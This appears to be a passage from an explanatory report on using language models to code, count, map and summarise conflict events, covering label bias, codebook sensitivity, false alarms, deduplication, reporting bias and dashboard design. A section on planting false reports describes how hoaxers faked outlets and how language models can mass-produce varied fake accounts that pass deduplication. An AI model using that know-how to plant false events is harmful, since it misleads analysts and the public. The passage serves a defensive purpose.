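Muki and Owolabi then changed single words or phrases in notes describing fairly clear-cut events, and counted how often a model's label changed. They used neutral edits, such as replacing "said" with "stated", as a baseline. In the Nigerian notes, adding "unprovoked" changed 21.1% of labels and "using excessive force" changed 19.3%, compared with 4.4% for neutral edits. The Nigerian figures are based on 114 instances each, but these seem to be six models' answers to only 19 notes. In the Cameroonian notes, the same two phrases changed labels only slightly more often than neutral edits did. The paper's headline figure, 66.7% for adding "violating human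 rights" in Cameroon, is based on only six instances.

The effect therefore looks real in Nigeria and uncertain in Cameroon. Governments and armed groups choose such words deliberately in their statements, so a model this sensitive to wording would partly record whose version of events the news agency had used. The adapted models were much less sensitive, and no edit changed any of AfroConfliBERT's labels in Cameroon.

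Asking a model to explain its label may not reveal the problem. When a change of wording altered Llama's label, its explanation nearly always changed too, but the explanation mentioned the new wording in only 18% of cases. For Mistral, the figure was 8%.

Muki and Owolabi also conclude that bias by type of actor remained after adaptation, but their evidence for this is weaker. Their main measure compares how often a model applied the "violence against civilians" label to events involving state forces and to events involving other armed groups. In Nigeria, the two adapted models applied it about 31 and 32 percentage points less often to events involving state forces. The abstract gives 36.5%, but the closest figure in the results, 36.4, is for the unadapted Llama.

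This measure ignores how often each side actually attacked civilians. Suppose that soldiers attacked civilians in 20 of their 100 recorded events and rebels did so in 50 of theirs. Even a model that labelled every event correctly would show a gap of 30 points. A fairer test takes only the real attacks on civilians and compares the share of each side's attacks that the model recognised. In Nigeria, AfroConfliLLAMA's share was 6.6 points lower for state forces than for other groups. AfroConfliBERT's was 4.0 points lower, which could be chance, but in Cameroon it wrongly labelled state forces' actions as attacks on civilians more often than other groups' actions. The unadapted Mistral's share in Nigeria was 22.5 points lower for state forces. Some bias probably survived adaptation, but it was much smaller than the headline figure suggests.

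The study tested general models with only 3 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is very small, and its prompt listed ACLED's category names without their definitions. A larger model with the full codebook would probably do better. But the models had an easier task than coding a raw news article, because they read ACLED's own notes, in which a researcher had already isolated one event and named the people involved. The adapted models had also learned from tens of thousands of notes in the same style, so their scores of 94 to 97% might fall considerably on a radio transcript.

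Muki and Owolabi suggest letting a general model label only the events on which its confidence is high and having people review the rest. In Nigeria, Llama could label 84% of events this way with about 89% accuracy. In Cameroon, people would have to review roughly 47% of events for Mistral to label just over 80% of the rest correctly.

### Larger and newer models

Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, tested commercial models on 2,000 records from the Global Terrorism Database. Each had to sort descriptions of attacks into nine types without seeing any examples. Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 65.9% of the records entirely right, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 got 61.0% and DeepSeek V3.2 got 56.5%. ConfliBERT, a far smaller model built for texts about conflict and trained on labelled records from the same database, got 79.7%.

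The commercial models did well when a report's wording made the category obvious. Gemini, for example, almost matched ConfliBERT on bombings. But the commercial models failed almost completely on the category "Unknown", which makes up about a tenth of the records, because the prompt didn't explain when human coders use it. This failure could account for a good part of the gap between them and ConfliBERT. A more capable model would have the same difficulty unless someone gave it the rule or some examples.

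No published test appears to measure how accurately the flagship models of late 2026 code conflict events. Meher's test mostly used cheaper, faster versions, and AI has improved a great deal since, so his percentages probably understate what an agency could achieve today with a good prompt and the full codebook.

Fan (2025), in *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth*, used a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a different task. The model searched the web for the main events between pairs of countries in each year since 1960, then classified and scored them. Trained coders researched a sample of 200 combinations of country pair and year without seeing the model's results. Of the 856 events the model had listed for this sample, only three were fabricated. Fan also compared the full database with 4,670 documented developments, such as sanctions and the outbreak of wars, and found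 an event pointing in the expected direction for 92% of them. This is a good result, but many sources describe events of that importance, whereas a single local report about Dareva gives a model much less information.

### Scoring well without following the rules

Analysts rely on a codebook for the meaning of a label, which only works if the program applies the codebook's definitions. A study by He and colleagues tested whether four downloadable models of 7 to 9 billion parameters do this. For each of 1,033 examples of news text, the models had to classify what one named actor did to another, using PLOVER's 15 main categories. They received the category names alone, the names with short definitions, or a fuller codebook with examples and rules for difficult cases. Under one rule, sending peacekeepers to help counts as aid, not military mobilisation.

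The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A program with a precision of 80% and a recall of 50% has an F1 of 0.62. He and colleagues calculated F1 for each category and averaged the results, so that rare categories counted as much as common ones. The average rose from 0.457 with category names alone to 0.574 with short definitions and 0.633 with the fuller codebook. More detailed descriptions helped less with the simpler choice between cooperation and conflict, where the average rose only from 0.893 to 0.914.

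He and colleagues then reversed the order of the codebook's entries and ran 312 of the examples again. The names and definitions were the same, so no label should have changed, but 21.2% did. Accuracy rose only from 61.9% to 62.5%, so about as many labels must have gone from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Checking accuracy alone would not have revealed these changes.

Reordering a codebook can change the labels a program assigns, which can mislead an analyst who follows a trend. Suppose a ministry counts monthly threats between two neighbouring countries, and in June its supplier puts the codebook's entries into alphabetical order. A fifth of the labels could change even though the two governments are behaving as before. If the number of threats then rises, the analyst can't tell from the program's unchanged accuracy figure whether the rise is real. The analyst could still follow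 the trend if the program made the same mistakes every month.

How the program chose a label also matters to an analyst who looks at a single record. The label "mobilisation" should mean that the program has applied the rule about peacekeepers. If the program instead chose it because of the order of a list or an association with words like "troops", the published definition doesn't describe what is in the column. The analyst may then explain the label to a minister by citing a rule that the program never applied.

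The researchers also reassigned the category names to different definitions to test whether the models followed the definitions. The F1 scores were all below 0.2. However, parts of the prompt still used the original names, so the models may have received contradictory instructions, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The reversed codebook is better evidence because it doesn't have this flaw.

An earlier system that turns the codebook into hand-written statements and a decision tree scored 0.824, well above all the language models. It takes more work to build, but it applies the rules in the same order every time. Larger language models may also be more consistent than the four small ones in this study. A buyer can test this cheaply by running the same few hundred reports twice, with the codebook in a different order each time.

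### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

A program can classify 95% of reports correctly and still be wrong in most of its alerts. Suppose 10,000 reports arrive and 1% of them, or 100, are about attacks. The program flags 95 of those 100, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 reports. Only 95 of its 590 alerts are correct, so its precision is about 16%.

The general formula is:

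precision = (recall × share of attacks) ÷ (recall × share of attacks + false-alarm rate × share of other reports)

Changing one number at a time shows what helps.

| Change | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| The program catches every attack | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| It wrongly flags 1% of the other reports | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% of the other reports | 95 | 10 | 90% |
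| Half of all reports are about attacks | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

Reducing false alarms greatly improves precision, while catching every attack barely improves it. The last row shows why laboratory results can mislead. Developers often test on samples in which half the examples are positive, as *Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries* (2023) did for one automatic coder. The program in the table would have a precision of 95% on such a sample, but 16% on the real stream of reports. Muki and Owolabi's test contained no irrelevant news, so it couldn't measure this kind of false alarm.

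Most material in real news streams is irrelevant, even after a keyword search. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) matched newswire articles to conflict events recorded by human coders at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. It found matches for 54,669 articles, while about 2.1 million others contained the same search terms but matched no event. Some of those were still about conflict, but many used the language of war to describe subjects such as sport, company news or disease. If the matched articles were the only relevant ones, they would make up 2.5% of the total, and the precision of the program in the example would be about 33%.

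Meher's results show the same effect in practice. He trained a general-purpose model on the terrorism database and looked at attack types that each made up less than 1% of cases, such as hijackings. For these types, the model's false-alarm rate was only 0.3%, but its precision was 37%. ConfliBERT had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a precision of 74%.

A precision of 16% may be acceptable for triage, because an analyst reads 590 reports instead of 10,000 and finds 95 of the 100 attacks. If the records go onto a map without review, however, about five out of every six dots are false. Running a second program over the 590 flagged reports would raise precision to about 78% if it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first program's. Their mistakes are likely to be related, though, because the same wording can cause errors in both.

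### How human coders compare

People make these mistakes too, and several studies have measured how often human coders disagree. Ma and colleagues trained three doctoral students in international politics, who then coded the 356 government passages independently. Their agreement averaged 0.907 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers attribute this very high score to a codebook with exhaustive definitions and many examples.

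Agreement was lower with messier sources. Gu and colleagues had terrorism experts fill in nine fields, such as the target, the weapon and the number of deaths, from sets of news reports. When the experts worked without a model, their agreement ranged from 0.40 to 0.79, depending on the set of reports and how strictly the researchers compared answers. The strictest comparison required the same wording, so "police car" and "police vehicle" would count as a disagreement. Without having seen the model's answers, the experts matched them more than 55% of the time, nearly as often as they matched each other's.

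In Fan's audit, too, the model agreed with a trained coder about as well as a second trained coder did. The coders' yearly scores for how friendly or hostile two countries were correlated at 0.76 with each other and at 0.80 with the model's. Yearly scores average over several events, so they can hide mistakes about individual ones.

*Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries* goes further, rating its automatic coder "well above human performance" in most categories, although this is the developers' assessment of their own product. *Challenges and Applications of Automated Extraction of Socio-political Events from Text* points out a more general problem, that researchers often use human labels as a gold standard without testing them. This also affects Muki and Owolabi's study, because if an ACLED researcher had mislabelled an event, a model that labelled it correctly would have been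 marked wrong.

Unlike programs, people also tire, and may read the fortieth report of the day less carefully than the first. But human errors are easier to contain. A coder who misunderstands a rule affects only their own share of the records, and a reviewer may notice that a colleague codes the same kind of event differently. A model that misapplies the rule does so in every country at once, with no second coder's work to compare against. The result can be a one-sided pattern of errors, such as Gemma's 62 mislabelled battles with no errors in the other direction.

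In Gu and colleagues' study, experts who could see the model's suggestions finished about 25% faster, and their agreement rose to between 0.66 and 0.88. The higher agreement doesn't prove they were more accurate, because people who start from the same suggestion agree more often even when it is wrong.

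## Errors in counting reports and drawing them on a map

Accurate records can still give a misleading total if the person using them confuses events, reports and records. A single event may produce no published reports or hundreds, and a database may hold one record of it or ten.

Suppose three violent incidents take place in one week in the invented country around Dareva.

| Incident | Outlets reporting it | Records after imperfect deduplication | Events |
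|---|---|---|---|
| Gunmen shoot a herder in a remote valley | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Soldiers fight rebels near Dareva | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| A bomb explodes at a market in the capital | 40 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 10 | 3 |

An analyst who counts reports will place 89% of the week's violence in the capital, compared with 70% if they count records and a third if they count events. If the next week is identical except that 80 outlets cover the bombing instead of 40, the number of reports rises from 45 to 85, but there are still three events.

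A count of reports measures media attention, which a diplomat may care about because heavy coverage often puts pressure on governments to respond. But it is a poor measure of violence and a weak guide to how sure an analyst can be that an event happened. If 39 of the 40 outlets copied one news agency, the analyst has a single source for the bombing, while the four reports from Dareva may come from four reporters who each spoke to witnesses.

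### One event split, two events merged

Deduplication sometimes leaves several records of one event, and accounts of a real strike show how this could happen. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, spells the school's name Shajarah Tayyebeh and puts the dead at more than 150. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* spells it Shajareh Tayyebeh and puts the dead at over 170. A person sees at once that these are the same strike, but a program that compares names and death tolls might keep two records.

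Deduplication can also merge separate events. If two bombs explode in the same city on the same afternoon, the reports share a place, a date and most of their wording, and the program may keep only one record. An analyst then sees a single attack and may miss a sign of a coordinated campaign.

Developers set a similarity threshold, which is how closely two reports must match before the program treats them as one event. With a higher threshold, the program will merge fewer separate events but split more single events.

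Duplicate records and mistaken merges tend to affect different kinds of event. A massacre or mass abduction stays in the news for weeks while the reported toll changes, so a program has many chances to create a duplicate record. Small attacks in one district resemble each other, and a local station may describe them in nearly the same words each time, so a program is more likely to merge them. The total can therefore be about right while the largest events look larger than they were and some of the smallest disappear.

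Clionadh Raleigh, ACLED's founder, and two colleagues described in 2023 how two automated datasets handled repeated reports of the same event. GDELT looked for further mentions of an event only during the 15 minutes in which it first appeared, although journalists usually update a story over hours or days. ICEWS generally removed repeats of a story by the same publisher but kept those by other publishers. One agency dispatch printed in 40 newspapers could therefore produce 40 records. Newer systems that group articles before creating events should do better, but they still need a rule to decide which articles belong together.

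### Events that nobody reports

Deduplication can't restore an event that nobody reported. Reporting bias arises when journalists cover some events more readily than others because of where they happen or who wants to read about them. The effect on a count is simple to write down:

reported events = actual events × share that somebody reports

Suppose a city has 100 violent incidents and reporters cover 80% of them, while a rural province has 200 and reporters cover 30%. The data will show 80 incidents in the city and 60 in the province, which reverses the true order. If a phone company then extends its network into the province and reporters start covering 60% of incidents there, the province's count will double to 120 without any increase in violence.

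In *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, Nils Weidmann (2016) compared press-based event data on Afghanistan with the US military's own log of incidents. Incidents in areas with mobile phone coverage were more likely to appear in the press data. A researcher who used only the press data could have concluded that phones cause violence, when part of the pattern arose because witnesses could call a journalist.

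Öberg (2025), in *Measurement Sophistry*, explains that local outlets report smaller events and give more detail than national and international ones, but are also more likely to favour one side, because their audiences do. National and international outlets pass on the news they expect their own audiences to want. Deadly events are more likely to reach the international press than threats, troop movements or peaceful protests. An analyst who adds local sources will therefore find more events but also take in more partisan accounts of them.

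Öberg cites Croicu and Eck (2022), who checked ACLED against the records of a UN peacekeeping mission in Darfur. None of the troop movements the mission recorded matched one in ACLED. Öberg has an interest in this result, because he directs the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a competing collection that includes only deadly events. But the result is a useful warning to anyone who hopes to anticipate an offensive from press-based data, because they would look for troop movements.

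Press freedom affects the data in the same way. A government that closes newspapers can make its country look calmer during the months when it is using the most force, and a democracy with hundreds of local papers can look more violent than a dictatorship. Reports that do appear may also lack details. Mexican journalists often leave criminal groups unnamed because naming them can get a reporter killed, so the data don't show which group was involved. Raleigh and her colleagues note that English-language coverage of foreign conflicts thins out in December, when many journalists are on leave, so an apparent lull in a conflict around Christmas may only reflect reduced reporting.

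Comparing a district with itself over time is safer than comparing it with another district, because reporting conditions are more likely to be similar. But if a new phone mast goes up or a radio station closes, those conditions change and even this comparison becomes unreliable.

### Why datasets disagree about the same country

In *Using machine-coded event data for the micro-level study of political violence*, Hammond and Weidmann (2014) compared GDELT with two hand-coded datasets to see whether it located violence correctly within countries. They called the overall correlation "mediocre" and found major geographic bias at the local level. They suggested that researchers studying local conflict might want to wait for more reliable geocoding before relying heavily on GDELT.

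Their results describe GDELT as it was in 2014. Language models can use far more of an article's context to work out a location, but they can't identify a village that the article doesn't name. GDELT Cloud still places most of its events at the central point of a country or region, so the advice still applies to anyone using it to compare towns.

Human-coded datasets disagree too. Raleigh and her colleagues pointed out that ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths in Mexico in 2021, while UCDP recorded 28. They blamed the gap on UCDP's definitions, which they said excluded killings by unnamed armed groups.

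Öberg replied that they had misread the data. The figure of 28 covered only deliberate attacks on civilians, one of UCDP's three categories of violence. Across all three, UCDP recorded almost 19,000 deaths in Mexico that year, more than twice ACLED's total of roughly 8,300. It identified 110 of the dead as civilians and 262 as gang members, and listed the others, more than 18,000, as unknown because its sources didn't identify them.

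Most of the gap between ACLED's count of civilian deaths (6,739) and UCDP's (110) comes from how much a coder may infer about a victim. ACLED's figure depends on judgements that UCDP's coders thought the evidence couldn't support. UCDP's figure includes only the victims it could identify as civilians, so a minister who hears "110 civilians died" will be badly misinformed even though the database entry is correct.

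In the Philippines, the totals differ because the two datasets count different kinds of violence. For 2020, ACLED recorded more than 1,287 events and 1,496 deaths, and UCDP recorded 157 events and 374 deaths. ACLED includes killings in the government's campaign against drug suspects, while UCDP's definitions exclude most of them. UCDP records an event only if it caused at least one death and belongs to a conflict or series of attacks that caused at least 25 deaths in a calendar year. Öberg argues that a dataset designed to measure war would become less accurate if it included every other kind of political violence. He is right about research on the causes of civil war, but an embassy writing safety advice for Manila needs the wider definition.

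The two sides also disagree about plain facts. Raleigh and her colleagues wrote that UCDP had no record of violence by Pokot militias in Kenya. Öberg lists nine conflicts in UCDP between Pokot and other ethnic groups, with more than twice as many deaths as ACLED recorded, and tells readers how to look them up. His case is stronger here because readers can check it, although both sides are defending their own product. Öberg and Yilmaz (2025) continued the argument in a journal article, *Measurement issues in conflict event data*.

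### The map of kidnappings in Nigeria

On 14 April 2014, the insurgent group Boko Haram abducted schoolgirls from Chibok, a small town in north-east Nigeria. FiveThirtyEight, an American data journalism site, then published two articles that used GDELT to trace kidnappings in Nigeria since the early 1980s. The first plotted the kidnappings over time, and The GDELT Project praised it as a "great timeline analysis" in *FiveThirtyEight Explores Nigerian Kidnapping Trends Using GDELT* (2014). The second, published on 13 May, showed them on an animated map. Within days FiveThirtyEight added a long correction, which Salon reprinted in full in *FiveThirtyEight issues brutally honest correction* (2014).

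The basic mistake was to count each GDELT record as a separate kidnapping. OpenNews' *GDELT and the Problem of Decontextualized Data* quotes the claim in FiveThirtyEight's first article that Nigeria had seen 2,285 kidnappings in the first four months of 2014, including 151 on the day of the Chibok abduction. GDELT had picked up many reports of one crime. FiveThirtyEight conceded that it should have written "media reports of kidnappings". That wording is also slightly inaccurate, because GDELT removes some repeats, so the number of records matches neither the number of articles nor the number of kidnappings.

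The articles then drew a trend from these numbers. Online news had grown enormously since the 1980s, so records of kidnappings would have multiplied even if the number of kidnappings had stayed the same. FiveThirtyEight tried to correct the first article by dividing kidnapping records by all GDELT records for the same day. This adjusts for the growth in news. If kidnapping records rise from 100 out of 10,000 to 300 out of 30,000, the share stays at 1%. But the share can also change for reasons unrelated to the number of kidnappings. A war on another continent can lower it while kidnappings rise, and a worldwide campaign about one abduction can raise it while they fall. According to OpenNews, readers could learn a great deal from the corrected figures about bias in the international media, but very little about kidnapping in Nigeria.

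Duplicate reports made the recent rise look steeper. Early reports said that more than 100 girls were missing. The figure then changed to 200, to 130, to 234 after parents made their own count, and finally to 276. Contradictory reports of the same event are harder to recognise as duplicates, and FiveThirtyEight accepted that this probably explained at least part of the increase.

Another error created a hot spot on the map. When a report named no location within Nigeria, GDELT placed the kidnapping at the centre of the country, and the map did not distinguish it from kidnappings with a known location. OpenNews says this hot spot was in Kaduna state, while Raleigh and her colleagues place it in the Federal Capital Territory around Abuja, which FiveThirtyEight had singled out for its unusually high rate. GDELT may also have placed kidnappings in Abuja because government officials comment on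 them from there.

FiveThirtyEight had also published a map of kidnappings per 100,000 people. Dividing by population is good practice, but here it made the map look more careful without making it more accurate, because the number being divided was still a measure of news coverage.

A specialist on Nigeria could have seen from the chart alone that something was wrong. Insurgents in the Niger Delta had used kidnapping much more often in the 2000s than Boko Haram did, yet the chart showed far fewer kidnappings a day in that decade than in early 2014. Erin Simpson, a social scientist who had worked on GDELT's software, made many of these criticisms on Twitter the day the map appeared. She concluded that being on a map does not make something true (quoted in Lumley, 2014, *One of the things social media is good for*).

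### What can go wrong on the map itself

A map designer has to give every record on the map a position and every area a colour, even where the data provides no basis for either. Many systems place a report that says only "in Nigeria" at a default point, although the designer could list it beside the map or shade the whole country. Default points produced a hot spot in the middle of Yemen, where few people live and there was little fighting.

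Suppose 60 of a province's 100 records name no town and are plotted at the province's centre, which is a hillside, while the largest town has 15. The map will show most of the violence on the hillside, and the town will look fairly quiet. The database may code how precise each location is, as ACLED's does, but readers can't see this if the map draws every record as the same red dot.

**Counts and rates.** A coastal province with 4 million people has 80 attacks in a year, and a highland province with 200,000 people has 12. That is 2 attacks per 100,000 people on the coast and 6 in the highlands. An aid agency deciding where to keep most of its medical supplies may want the count, while someone assessing the danger to an ordinary resident needs the rate. Rates can mislead when populations are small. One attack in a district of 5,000 people gives a rate of 20 per 100,000, which could make that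 district the darkest on the map.

**Missing data.** A district with no dots on the map may have been peaceful, or nobody may have reported the violence there, or the collection software may have failed. If the map shows all three cases in the same colour, readers will usually assume peace. This is most dangerous during a siege or a phone shutdown, when reports can stop and make the worst week of a war look like the calmest. One easy check is to count all news from the district, including weather and sport. If the local station is broadcasting as usual and mentions no fighting, that is some evidence of peace. If it has stopped broadcasting, the map should show the district as unknown.

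The choice of colour thresholds can change how a map looks even when the data stay the same. For example, a designer might use three colours to map six districts with between 2 and 60 events each.

| Rule for choosing the colour | 2 | 3 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps: 0–20, 21–40, 41–60 | Pale | Pale | Pale | Pale | Pale | Dark |
| Equal numbers of districts | Pale | Pale | Medium | Medium | Dark | Dark |
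| Fixed thresholds at 10 and 50 | Pale | Pale | Pale | Medium | Medium | Dark |

If a map divides the range of counts into equal steps, districts with 2 and 14 events can get the same colour. Putting equal numbers of districts in each colour can make 14 events look as bad as 60. Fixed thresholds can give 9 and 11 different colours, although two duplicate reports could account for the gap. If software recalculates equal steps every week and the highest count falls from 60 to 14 because the worst district becomes peaceful, a district with 11 events can turn from pale to dark although its own count has not changed.

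A map can also show outdated information. According to the US military's preliminary assessment, reported by the Arms Control Association, American intelligence maps didn't show that the building in Minab, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. In March 2026, officials told *The New York Times* that human error was a likelier cause than new technology. Torpey, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that by September officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review were also blaming overreliance on Palantir's AI technology. Both explanations can be true. If people fail to update a record and the software displays it like a new one, users have no reason to question it. If the map showed when each record was last checked, users would at least have a reason to question the old ones.

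Civilian event maps have the same weakness on a smaller scale. A pin for an unconfirmed explosion may stay on the map after the authorities have denied that the explosion happened, and a report published today may describe an attack from last month. A label such as "updated two minutes ago" usually gives the time of the last download, which may be long after anyone last checked the events.

### Whether showing uncertainty helps

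Experiments on weather and transport forecasts suggest that showing uncertainty generally doesn't confuse people or weaken their trust, though designers sometimes leave it out because they fear it will. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), Joslyn and LeClerc asked participants to run an imaginary road maintenance company and decide whether to pay for salting the roads or risk a larger penalty if ice formed. Those who saw uncertainty estimates with the temperature forecast made better decisions than those who saw the temperature alone, and they trusted the forecast more. Advice on whether to salt didn't improve decisions by itself, but combining it with uncertainty estimates gave the best results.

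The way a display shows uncertainty affects the decisions people make with it. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which people chose when to leave for a bus and were paid according to their choices. The best display used 50 dots, each representing an equally likely arrival time. People using it earned 97% of the best expected payoff, about five percentage points more than people who saw only a single predicted time. Written descriptions of the uncertainty worked less well than the dots.

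If a conflict map marks a vague location with a large circle, a reader may think the circle means a large battle. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, studied a similar problem in forecasts of a hurricane's path. One common design draws a cone that widens as the forecast becomes less certain, and some participants took the wider part to mean a larger storm. Drawing many possible paths instead gave people a better sense of the probabilities, but they then worried too much about a place that one of the lines crossed.

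None of these experiments used conflict data. Weather forecasters can compare thousands of past forecasts with what happened and calculate how often they were wrong, but conflict analysts rarely have a complete list of events to compare with their data. Designers can show how exact a location is, or how many independent sources support a record, but a precise percentage of unreported attacks would usually be a guess.

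### Public dashboards in the Iran war

The war with Iran in 2026 brought this kind of map to a mass audience. *'God's view'* (Forster, 2026) describes two free websites that use AI to turn large amounts of data into interactive world maps. World Monitor displays more than 450 data sources, including live webcams, AI-selected news headlines, and the locations of protests, earthquakes and GPS jamming. Monitor the Situation, which an employee of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped create, tracks subjects ranging from internet outages to the whereabouts of world leaders. One Friday in March, more than 3,200 people were watching it at once. The screen showed frigates near Cyprus, military planes flying towards the Gulf, and a pin for unconfirmed reports of a drone strike on Dubai.

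Elie Habib, who runs a music streaming company, built World Monitor over a weekend in January 2026 by having AI write the code. He says writing it by hand would have taken at least a year. The site had received 4.4 million visits by mid-March. Habib told Forster that it carried no advertising because he didn't want to profit from the war. He wanted to understand what was happening in the world, and said his next task was to separate signals from noise. Other programmers can inspect the site's code for errors and suggest changes, some of which he has adopted, but they still have to check each event against its source.

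Wei Sun, an AI analyst at Counterpoint Research, defended the dashboards as more than "eye-candy" and said they meet a real need for speed and a sense of control in a crisis, but she cautioned that "they are not truth engines". She saw a particular risk that a model would make things up when judging an event's importance or cause. Silverman (2026), in *I analyzed 38 "situation monitoring" dashboards. Here are the ones worth using*, was harsher. He thought many of the sites gave users only the illusion of being expert observers, though he recommended some to journalists and researchers.

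The most serious weakness of dashboards that map reported events is that they put very different kinds of evidence side by side. Seismometers detect earthquakes directly, while a report of a drone strike may come from one anonymous account. When both appear as pins on the same map, a rumour can seem as reliable as a measurement. Some dashboards also show live feeds from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes such as whether a leader will lose power. A false report could move the odds, and a viewer might then take the new odds as independent confirmation of the report.

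Images became less useful for settling such doubts. *Not Only Missiles and Planes* (Wolman, 2026), a Hebrew article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes AI-altered satellite pictures and decoy targets as tools of deception in the war. An altered picture can show damage that never occurred. Decoys can fool an analyst even in a genuine picture, so software that detects manipulated images won't catch them.

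Fakes also gave people an excuse to dismiss real evidence. The EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that five days into the war, people were sharing false material as real and flagging real images as false. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) begins with the strike on the Minab school and argues that generative AI lets every side exchange "documented reality for permanent doubt". The stricter an automatic filter for fakes is, the more genuine pictures of atrocities it will also remove.

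### Planting false reports

Anyone who knows which sources a system reads can try to put a false event into its data. A hoax in Louisiana shows how much effort someone may put into this. On 11 September 2014, hoaxers used text messages and dozens of Twitter accounts to report a nonexistent explosion at a chemical plant. They had also made a fake image of CNN's website, a video in which the Islamic State appeared to claim responsibility, and working copies of local news sites. Adrian Chen (2015), in *The Agency*, linked the hoax to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran false social media accounts.

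A program that treated reports from several outlets as confirmation would have counted the hoax as confirmed, because the hoaxers had faked the outlets too. Language models have since made this much easier. One person can now produce a hundred differently worded accounts of an invented clash in the local language. The varied wording makes the accounts look independent, and the shared place and date help a deduplication program group them into one apparently well-supported event.

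Collecting reports only from a list of trusted sources excludes most invented outlets, but it fails if somebody takes over a trusted one. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that there had been explosions at the White House and that President Obama had been injured. American share prices fell by about 1% within minutes and recovered once the agency denied the story. A system that collects news every 15 minutes could have recorded the attack before collecting the denial. Because the denial is a separate article, the false record may stay in the database unless a person or program connects the two.

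Holding back an alert until somebody has contacted a second source would stop many hoaxes but also delay true warnings. A reasonable compromise is to show analysts the report immediately, clearly marked as unconfirmed, and keep it out of counts and automatic alerts until someone has checked it.

An army can manipulate reporting without inventing an event. It can describe a real clash as an "unprovoked" attack, the kind of wording that changed models' labels in Muki and Owolabi's test. It can also blame a real bombing on its enemy, in which case the place, date and death toll will all pass a check but the actor will be wrong. Cutting a district's phone lines or frightening its reporters may work even better, because unreported attacks leave no false record for an analyst to find.

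## What machine-written summaries leave out or add

Event records and maps follow a written codebook, so an analyst can look up why a clash appears as a red dot. A person or model writing a summary has no such codebook for choosing which parts of the reports a busy reader should know, and two careful people could choose differently without either being wrong.

A summary is supposed to stay within the reports while leaving out most of what they contain. Extraction, by contrast, fills in the fields of an event record, and assessment goes beyond the reports to judge what they mean, for example that the army is losing control of a district. One word can turn a summary into an assessment. "Fighting around Dareva intensified" compares this week with an earlier one, and if that comparison isn't in any report, the summariser added it. The AI "coworkers" that the CIA plans are explicitly meant to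 draft assessments, but a summary can contain an assessment that nobody requested.

### How a model turns many reports into a paragraph

The first step is retrieval, in which software turns the analyst's question into a search, ranks the results and passes the top ones to the model, perhaps 20 out of 400. The report ranked 21st can't affect the summary, however important it is. This step isn't needed if the analyst uploads a fixed set of files that the model can read in one go.

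A model that summarises reports has to select points, compress them and put them into words. It often selects points that many reports repeat. Compression merges details, so three different death tolls may become "dozens". The wording can also add meaning, as when "after" becomes "in response to", which implies that one event caused another.

A language model generates a summary piece by piece, without recording each omission or addition. Some systems have the model write notes first. An analyst can inspect these notes, but they also leave out some of the source material.

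### Five reports and one fluent summary

Suppose an explosion destroys a grain store in Dareva on the night of Sunday 14 June 2026, and the analyst's system finds five reports.

| | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National news agency | The defence ministry says Northern Front fighters attacked the grain store and killed 31 civilians |
| 2 | Newspaper in the capital | The agency's text, without the words "the defence ministry says" |
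| 3 | Foreign broadcaster | At least 31 people died in a rebel attack, according to the agency |
| 4 | Dareva's radio station | The hospital has received nine bodies, and injured people told nurses that shells came from the army's side of the river |
| 5 | Monitoring group | It has confirmed 12 deaths and can't yet say who was responsible; the Northern Front denies involvement |

A model might summarise them like this:

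> Northern Front fighters attacked a grain store in Dareva on Sunday night, killing at least 31 civilians, multiple sources confirmed. The attack is the latest in the group's campaign against the region's food supply.

It reads well, and it contains five different faults.

| Words in the summary | Fault | What the reports support |
|---|---|---|
| "Northern Front fighters attacked" | Lost attribution | The defence ministry, which is a party to the war, says so |
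| "at least 31" | False certainty | 31 is the highest of three figures, and "at least" turns it into a minimum |
| "multiple sources confirmed" | Copies treated as independent confirmation | Reports 1, 2 and 3 all come from one ministry statement |
| "the latest in the group's campaign" | Unsupported statement | No report mentions a campaign |
| (Nothing) | Omission | Two lower counts, the testimony about army shells and the rebels' denial |

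Analysts usually check a summary by clicking on a citation to see whether the source contains the claim. This would expose the invented campaign, but not the lost attribution if the citation led to the newspaper, which states the ministry's claim as fact. It can't expose an omission, because missing information has no citation to click on. The analyst would have to open reports 4 and 5, which the summary gives no reason to do.

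A fairer version might read:

> The defence ministry says the Northern Front killed 31 civilians in Dareva on Sunday night, which the rebels deny. The hospital received nine bodies, and a monitoring group has confirmed 12 deaths. Injured people told nurses the shells came from the army's side of the river. The monitoring group has not established who fired.

The fairer version takes 54 words instead of 34, so a tight word limit makes the first version more likely. The fairer version also leaves open the possibility that the ministry is right. Nine bodies at the hospital and 12 confirmed deaths are compatible with a true total of 31 if rescuers haven't finished digging.

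### Three copies of one claim

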